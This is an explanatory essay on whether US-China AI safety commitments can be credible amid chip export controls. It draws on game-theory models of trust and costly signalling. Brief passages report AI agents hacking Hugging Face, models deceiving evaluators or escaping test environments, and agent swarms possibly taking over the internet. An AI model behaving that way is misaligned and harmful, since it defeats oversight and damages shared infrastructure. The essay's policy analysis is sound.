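# Whether international AI safety cooperation can be credible between rivals who distrust each other and restrict each other's technology

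## The question and the background it needs

The United States and China develop the world's most capable AI systems. Their governments are negotiating over the dangers of those systems while the US restricts which computer chips Chinese companies may use to build them. Both policies advanced in the same week of November 2026. On the 16th the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and the rule took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same day Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury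 Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These events raise the question of whether either government should believe the other's commitments on AI safety. A commitment is credible when others have reason to think a party will keep it even once breaking it becomes tempting. Here the temptation is large. A government that holds back a powerful model for safety while its rival secretly presses on may lose a military and economic lead that it cannot regain. Disbelieving a sincere offer also does harm, because both countries then go without precautions that each would have accepted.

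The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Since January 2026 it has allowed licensed sales of some powerful chips while closing other routes to them. The two governments held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. They opened a dialogue that September and agreed in principle on a line for reporting serious AI incidents.

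### Compute and the companies that supply it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and specialised chips can do many of the multiplications at once. Running the finished model also takes chips. The non-profit Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 64 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

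The AI governance researcher Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that what Chinese developers lack most is advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot make up for missing chips. Qian also finds no large Chinese advantage in data, since laboratories in both countries draw on much the same internet for the first stage of training. The hardware shortage also makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to the scientists they would like to hire from America, because researchers with little compute can try fewer ideas.

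No country makes the best chips alone. The Californian company Nvidia designs the H100, a chip that many American data centres still use, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, according to Zhang's *H100 white paper*. The bank MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) reports that companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold large leads in design software, chip design, manufacturing equipment and high-end production. US law can therefore apply to a chip made in Taiwan, because its design and some of the tools used to make it are American. Export controls also work best when allied governments adopt similar ones, because their companies hold some of these leads.

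How much the controls matter depends on what China can make itself. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. If the US government approved sales of the B30A, a newer chip Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, the advantage would fall to less than fourfold. Trump did not approve the B30A, but reports of smuggled Nvidia chips make the figure of 31 an upper bound.

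### Total processing performance

US rules grade chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition is in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Most AI chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so one chip may have several TPP values, and the highest is the one that counts.

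For 16-bit numbers NVIDIA advertises a rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. That rate assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a table, and the legal definition leaves sparsity out. The rate without it is half as high, about 989 trillion. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, derives the same number from the hardware: 528 matrix-multiplying units, each performing 1,024 operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The 989 trillion already counts every multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the factor of 2 is inside it:

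TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, or roughly 16,000

With 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast on inputs half as long, and the result is the same.

| Chip or legal limit | TPP |
|---|---|
| Limit for chips with high performance per square millimetre | 1,600 |
| Nvidia H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market | about 2,400 |
| Limit for all data-centre AI chips | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 |
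| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 15,800 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case licences to China | 21,000 |

The H100 exceeds the 4,800 TPP limit a little more than threefold, but the Institute for Progress puts it almost ten times over the threshold, which fits the lower limit of 1,600. The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres, with a limit of 12 million according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

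TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it runs trained models faster because it has more and better memory. The H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second between memory and processor, against 3.2 for Huawei's 910C, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Huawei's chip was the strongest from any Chinese supplier when the US government approved H200 sales in December 2025, with Cambricon and Hygon further back. Per chip, it was about a quarter below the H200 on TPP and a third below on memory bandwidth. Qian thinks China remains far behind in the number of such chips it can produce.

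### Licences and the bodies that decide

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while case-by-case review means they weigh each application on its facts.

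In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from the first standard to the second for direct exports to China. Under the licence conditions (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. BIS and other reviewing agencies then approve or refuse. Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were scarce while China built up its own chip industry.

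The BIS press release on the November rule, BIS (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body for security policy. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule at all. Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI talks, so a Chinese negotiator weighing an American safety promise is dealing with the department that helped write the latest restriction.

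Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, who runs Chinese economic policy. The foreign and commerce ministries speak for China on export controls, and both opposed the November rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. At home, the cyberspace regulator oversees AI services, and a standards committee called TC260 publishes technical guidance. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. According to Zhao, TC260's AI safety framework covers the dangers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in more depth, but it is only guidance.

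Private companies hold the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu are among the main Chinese developers. Any promise governments make to each other about how models are trained or released is in practice a promise about what these companies will do.

### How far apart the models are

Chinese models trail American ones by about four to nine months, depending on the test and the date. Inc. Russia reports that in April 2026 the US standards institute NIST judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and related skills. Mozilla and Barry compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but this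 comparison is still only a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea saw a much narrower gap. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), he put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Lea took China's progress as a reason to doubt that the United States can keep its technological supremacy in AI over the long term. But a gap in points cannot be converted into a gap in time, and only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese. Newer results also show a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many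 tests, and the best Chinese model scored 47. The article connects the wider gap with two obstacles. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases after losing access to rented chips, and American companies have made distillation harder. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer some of the other model's ability. US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, and China calls the charge groundless.

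A lead of several months is enough for the US government to want to protect it, but a six-month pause that only the United States observed could erase it.

### The dangers that both countries recognise

Officials and analysts in both countries describe four dangers as shared: cyberattacks that use AI, the use of AI to make biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and accidental escalation between the two militaries. The evidence that the governments share these worries is uneven.

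It is strongest for loss of control. Xi raised the subject in Shenzhen, and Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents (agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as a topic for the talks. TC260's framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The danger is also no longer hypothetical. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026.

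The two governments have limited common ground on cyberattacks. Both have reason to fear that criminals or other non-state groups will use a capable model to attack power grids or banks. But each also suspects the other, and on his return from Shenzhen Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists biological misuse, in which a model helps a small group produce a pathogen, among the two countries' common concerns, but neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's mentions it.

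Accidental escalation means a conflict that neither government chose. An AI system might misread a radar signal and recommend a strike, or one government might mistake an attack by runaway AI agents for one the other government ordered. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding directly addresses this danger. Xinhua's version refers to human control in general and does not mention weapons.

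### Willingness, compliance and observability

Arguments about AI diplomacy often merge three separate questions: whether states want to cooperate at all (willingness), whether they will keep their word (compliance), and whether anyone could tell if they broke it (observability). Evidence on one question may be of little use in answering the others.

Summit statements are mainly evidence of governments' willingness to cooperate, and only on the subject each statement covers. A government can want a human in charge of weapons and still refuse every international rule on training models. Veja reports that Trump, on the day he met Xi, told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

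Compliance with an agreement depends on a government's incentives when it is tempted to cheat, and on whether it can bind its own companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories during training. No US regulation requires this, and Zhao finds that Chinese rules give outsiders no such continuing role. Either government could sincerely promise safe training and then fail to deliver it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the planned alert system does not involve the private sector, and he doubted that governments would use it effectively.

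Observability depends on what the parties promise, which helps in judging a disagreement between analysts who spoke to The Straits Times. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects substantive cooperation only after the parties trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks an alert system can begin from shared vulnerability, without strategic trust. Sun's view is plausible for an alert system, since a government that receives a false or late warning is seldom worse off than one that receives none. Chen's view is more convincing for harder subjects such as military AI, where a government that believes a false promise could suffer badly.

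Both governments have good reason to want the Shenzhen understanding on weapons, because neither gains from a war that a machine starts by mistake. But compliance is hard to verify, since a missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or a program gave the order. A limit on large data centres would be easier to check, because inspectors could examine buildings, power lines and chip purchases. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an offer to accept such a limit.

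## When a promise between rivals is believable

Two governments can both prefer restraint and still race, because neither can be sure of the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so each must protect itself, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

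Large AI data centres pose the same problem. One government may build them for medical research and to defend its own networks, but its rival has to consider the attacks that the same chips could support.

Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that others can see their good intentions. Jervis cites a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. In an exchange with Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof of guilt. Jervis also describes how British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They were anxious not to provoke a needless war, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Because a government can err in either direction, it needs some way to judge how much to trust a rival.

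### The trust threshold

Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will leave too. Game theorists also call this the assurance game. Each side likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to show restraint.

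Governments sometimes overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI training. For either of them there are four possible outcomes, each with a value:

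- R: both restrain themselves
- T: it races while the other restrains itself
- P: both race
- S: it restrains itself while the other races

Let p be the probability, in this government's judgement, that the other will show restraint. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the government gains by restraining itself alongside an honest partner, and the right side is what it loses to a dishonest one, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation by the other side at which cooperating is still worthwhile:

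p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In this example, R = 4, T = 3 and P = 2 for both governments. One government leads in AI and would lose little if the other deceived it, so its S is 0 and its threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. The other is behind and would lose a great deal, so its S is −4 and its threshold is 6/(1 + 6), or 0.86. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what either government would lose, but they show which changes would matter most.

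If both governments come to dread an unrestrained race, P might fall from 2 to 1. The leader's threshold then drops to 0.5, but the follower's drops only to 0.83, because the follower hesitates mainly out of fear of being cheated. Larger gains from cooperation lower both thresholds, to 0.40 for the leader and 0.67 for the follower if R is 6 and everything else is as before.

A check on the other side's conduct helps more. Suppose it has a 0.8 probability of catching cheating early enough for the deceived government to resume racing and end up with P. Restraining alone is now worth 0.2S + 0.8P, which is 1.6 for the leader and 0.8 for the follower, and the thresholds fall to 0.29 and 0.55. If the same check would also expose a government's own cheating, that government has less reason to cheat, because T becomes 0.2T + 0.8P, or 2.2.

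| | S | Threshold with no check | With a check on the rival | With a check on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Follower | −4 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

### Doubt and vulnerability

Trust is asymmetric when two parties differ in how far they believe each other, or in how much each loses if its trust is misplaced. Suppose each government puts the chance of the other's restraint at 0.75. Without a check, the leader will restrain itself and the follower won't, although they trust each other equally. Now suppose both would lose little, with S at 0, but one puts the chance at 0.75 and the other at 0.5. The more doubtful government will race. In either case, an outside observer sees a refusal and may well attribute it to bad faith.

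A doubtful government needs evidence about its rival's intentions, but such evidence does much less for a vulnerable one. If the follower's belief rose from 0.75 to 0.85, it would still race. With the check described above, it would cooperate even if its belief stayed at 0.75.

A leader that understands the follower's position will expect it to race. The leader's estimate of the chance that the follower will hold back then falls below 0.67, so the leader races too. An agreement therefore has to satisfy the more vulnerable government.

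Jervis illustrates the point with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to intervene in other states before trouble reached it. A state can also gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because it would then have less reason to fire them early. The drawback of such a policy is that a rival with less to fear is harder to coerce.

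It isn't obvious which government is more vulnerable over AI, since a one-sided pause could erase the American lead. Governments also act on the vulnerability they feel. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. They disagreed about S, so more information about Soviet intentions would not have settled the disagreement.

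### Building trust in small steps

A government that doubts a rival's promise will look for a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when such signals can succeed. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model.

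Kydd's states are either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to cheating, or hostile, preferring to cheat. Each knows its own type but not the other's. They deal with each other twice, and the stakes can be lower the first time. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other cheats. But a hostile state that cooperates with an honest partner also gives up what it could have gained by cheating, so it is always less willing to cooperate than a benign one. Some level of first-round stakes will therefore lead benign states to cooperate and hostile ones to cheat. If the stakes are too low, hostile states also cooperate, to set up a larger betrayal later, and if they are too high, even benign states don't dare to cooperate. Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a suitable level in between, however little they trust each other at the start, though the less they trust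 each other, the lower the first stakes must be.

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, to play this game for money. They assigned each player a type and told everyone the chance that a partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Cooperation in the first round was stronger evidence that a player was benign when that round was worth more. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth most. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate, as Kydd's model predicts.

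But the students cooperated much less often than the model predicts. At odds of one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even after moderate stakes, although the model predicts that they would succeed at some of those stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments. Still, Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation, and the shortfall was greatest where trust was lowest, the condition most like relations between Washington and Beijing.

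The results suggest that joining a line for reporting AI incidents, as a first step, would reveal little about either government's intentions. Membership requires so little that a government planning to cheat on a larger agreement would join too. The line may still be useful for other reasons. Opening one large data centre to foreign inspectors would reveal more, because a government with a secret training programme would risk exposing it. Jervis makes a related case for splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then check whether the other has kept its word before taking the next step, and risks only a small loss at each step.

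### Ways to make a promise costly to break

Small steps are one way to give a signal its cost. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested another in the 1950s, when American officials wanted to convince both allies and enemies that the United States would fight for distant countries. As Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts, Schelling's answer was that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands, so that it has no easy way out. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, set this method beside another. Leaders who tie their hands arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually because voters at home will punish them. Leaders who sink costs spend money at once, for instance by mobilising troops. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended the list to four:

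| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or allies would hold it to |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of the money | Assets left with a third party, which returns them if the state keeps its word |

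In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask which of these could reassure a government that expects the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI. Such a government might attack first if it believed its survival was at stake. It needs to believe a promise that the United States would leave it alone even when nothing forced the United States to do so.

Sunk costs can't show a rival that a government will be restrained. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive America and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained America would pay up to 10 for a signal that averts the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so the rival can't learn from the payment which kind it faces.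 Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows from Patell and Guest's model.

Tied hands can work in principle, because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 50. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary politics could impose one that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefits, and foreign governments can do little to punish a state that no longer needs them. Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would increase the political penalty somewhat, as would limits on covert action. Officials with a record of restraint might also help.

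They see more potential in reducible costs. The United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the network. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access would make it hard for China to make the same kind of deposit with American chips. But if the deposit has a return date, a government has a reason to wait until it gets its property back before breaking its promise. A deposit large enough to outweigh the benefits of dominance may be politically impossible, and a dominant state might take it back by force.

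The strongest commitment would remove the option of breaking it, for example if a country built AI systems that cannot help attack another country or that refuse to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be convinced that there was no secret model without the restriction.

All these proposals face two difficulties. Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem is that a penalty has to deter a much stronger state than the one that agreed to it. A sum that hurts today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Their "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because officials leave, their successors may want other things, and power itself may alter what a government wants. Jervis had already observed that leaders can't bind their successors, so a Chinese official who fully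 believes an American president still has to consider whether the next one will keep the promise.

These problems are most severe in the extreme case that Patell and Guest study. Most safety promises are narrower, such as testing a model before release. A country would gain less by breaking one, so a smaller penalty could deter it. Even in the extreme case, they think weaker assurance may be enough if the rival is unsure whether AI dominance is possible, whether America will achieve it or whether America would abuse it. This is because a signal only has to lift the rival's estimate from just below p* to just above it, and last until circumstances change. Frequent diplomacy also helps when intentions change, since each meeting gives the rival new evidence.

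### Whether a good record counts

Tied hands often depend on reputation, in that a state keeps its word because others will remember if it doesn't. Several political scientists doubt that others draw such lessons from a state's past behavior. Their debate is mostly about resolve, meaning whether a state will carry out a threat, but it is also relevant to promises of restraint.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that observers attribute an adversary's actions to its character when they dislike them and to its circumstances when they welcome them. An adversary that backs down in one crisis therefore does not gain a reputation for weakness. This argument is discouraging for AI agreements. If China kept a promise to limit training, American officials could say that it lacked the chips to do otherwise, and a single breach would confirm what they already thought.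 Daryl Press studied the records of crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), and concluded that leaders judged a threat by their opponent's present power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that studies of crises begin too late. If a state's reputation for firmness deters challengers, the crises in which it mattered most never happen. They also rejected the contrast between reputation and interests, because observers partly infer a state's interests from its past actions. Their statistical analysis of military disputes found that states' past behavior was closely connected to whether others challenged them later.

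The reply shows that past conduct can matter, but not that a good record is enough to make a promise believable. The leaders Press studied sensibly asked what their opponent stood to gain now, and in AI the answer can change within months. A record of honest incident reports is decent evidence that a government will send the next one, but much weaker evidence that it will keep to a limit on training, where it could gain far more by cheating. Patell and Guest cite research showing that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible, though they expect reputational costs to be too small to suffice on their own when the stakes are this high.

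### When cheating beats mutual restraint

The trust threshold exists only if a government prefers mutual restraint to successful cheating, and many people doubt that governments would have this preference with advanced AI. If T rises from 3 to 5, so that racing while the other side holds back is the best outcome of all, the leader's threshold becomes 2/(−1 + 2), or 2, which is higher than any probability can be. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing gives a government a better outcome whatever its rival does, so even complete trust in the rival's restraint would not give it a reason to hold back.

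Jervis notes that cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely, because a party that cheats forfeits later gains. This is less reassuring if one round of AI development could settle the contest. Verification, meaning procedures by which each party checks that the other is keeping the agreement, can help even when trust cannot, because it changes the payoffs. If cheating is caught in time four times out of five, T falls from 5 to 2.6, which is less than the 4 that mutual restraint brings. The thresholds then apply again, at 0.22 for the leader and 0.46 for the follower.

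A paper published in May 2026 questions whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right description in the first place. Opponents of a pause on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across the economy, say that it would hand the advantage to China. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to an investment plan of more than $53 billion that the chief executive of Alibaba had announced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, reply that racing also risks a disaster that would ruin the winner. In their model, a state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that has paused for safety has none, but it is less likely to win. Each state prefers to pause, provided that its rival does, when

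C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−h/σ)) / h − 1

C is the harm from losing control, relative to the benefit of a safe win. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. h is the risk of losing control, set here at 0.15. σ is uncertainty about the technology; when it is high, a burst of speed does less to help a side win.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and two evenly matched states, the formula gives a threshold for C of about 1.6. Below it, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the states are in the assurance game, where mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable and the outcome depends on trust. Once C passes about 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. In another situation, called Subversion, a leader with a comfortable advantage pauses and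 the follower tries to overtake it.

The argument shows that racing need not be in a state's interest, which counters the claim that a pause is irrational by definition. It gives less support to a lasting ban, because the pause in the model is temporary and one of the states still wins eventually. The model also leaves out the difficulty of verifying a pause, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge as a separate obstacle.

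Their claim that governments are moving towards the cooperative part of the model is weaker. Their evidence is expert statements, American opinion polls and official steps from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. It includes almost nothing about how Chinese leaders weigh the danger. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

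The model's most useful result for negotiators is that the weaker rival must see far more danger than the stronger one before it will accept a mutual pause. If the leader has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it will accept a pause once C reaches 0.3, because it would probably win a careful contest too. The follower will not accept one until C reaches 2.9. On these figures, China would have to rate the danger almost ten times as highly as the United States before it preferred a mutual pause. The United States could narrow the gap by making defeat less damaging. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold drops to 1.7. But the United States would have to promise to share the benefits of AI after winning, and that promise is subject to the power shift problem.

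## Why one safety norm reads as cooperation to one government and containment to another

A mutual pause costs the country that is behind more than the country that is ahead, although both would sign the same words. Most safety norms, meaning general rules of conduct for governments or developers, work the same way. What a norm costs a country depends on whether its developers lead or follow, whether they publish their models' weights, and whether they can buy the chips they want. For five norms that American and Chinese officials often dispute, the costs fall roughly like this:

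| Norm | Main cost to American developers | Main cost to Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Delay, which uses up part of their lead | Delay, and disclosure to foreigners if outsiders run the tests |
| Pacing frontier development | Loss of the lead, if China does not slow down too | A lasting second place, if everyone slows down |
| Human control | Little, until someone defines it | Little, until someone defines it |
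| A ban on distillation | Little, since they own the strongest models | Loss of a cheap way to catch up |
| Open access to models and supply chains | Loss of trade secrets and of the advantage in chips | Little, until their own models are worth protecting |

The wording of a norm also tells a government little about why its rival wants it. Officials infer the purpose from who proposed the norm, who would gain and what else the proposer is doing. Suppose a Chinese official thinks it equally likely that the US government mainly wants safety or mainly wants containment, a policy meant to hold back China's overall development. A safety-minded government would propose a slowdown that binds both countries equally with a probability of, say, 0.6. A containment-minded one would do so with a probability of only 0.2, because the slowdown would bind its own companies too. After hearing such a proposal,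 the official should put the chance that the US government mainly wants safety at

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Now suppose the same proposal comes with a ban on chip sales to China. If a safety-minded government would offer that package with a probability of 0.3 and a containment-minded one with a probability of 0.6, the official's estimate drops to 0.33. The numbers are invented, but they show that an official can be suspicious without being prejudiced. The result also depends heavily on the official's starting estimate. An official who began at 0.2 would reach only 0.43 even after the even-handed proposal.

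The American who drafted the package knows his own motives and may see the chip ban as a separate policy with its own justification. If China refuses the package, he is then likely to take the refusal as proof of bad faith, much as Senator Connally would have taken a Soviet objection to NATO.

### Testing before release

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cybersecurity of frontier models before their release. The Reuters journalist Laurie Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that US officials had floated a similarly light proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

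On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, Bessent said the American aim was a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. But he also told CNBC that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

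An American official can hold these views together because, on this account, the lead allows the United States to insist on safety. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes two separate aims. It welcomes the focus on non-state groups as a threat that both countries can accept as shared, but treats the remark about American values as an attempt to set norms for everyone, which could affect even the European Union.

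The sharpest Chinese reply came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The account is unofficial, but the Chinese government often uses it to signal policy. Its writers said that before any substantive talks, the United States must prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. They also wanted all parties to decide jointly what counts as a real security threat and what is only technological competition. They argued that the American idea of "control" would make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

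Part of this demand is reasonable. By early September the US government had not published the criteria for its own pre-release reviews, so no Chinese company could know whether American models had passed the test that Washington might one day ask it to take. The United States would lose little by publishing the criteria, as long as it left out details that could help attackers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Laurie Chen that Chinese officials worry the United States regulates its most advanced models too lightly, which suggests that they do not see testing only as a trap.

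Chinese officials have another reason to be wary of shared testing, because it reveals information about their country's AI. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials have recommended safety talks to Washington partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support for talks in Washington, but a suspicious official in Beijing would expect the Americans to be thinking this way.

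### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the best-known proposal for slowing AI development. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories and setting checkpoints that would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Amodei accepted that global pacing would require cooperation with China.

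In the same essay, Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Indian Express reports that he also asked for measures against distillation and the theft of model weights. He wanted democracies to have as large a lead as possible over autocracies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

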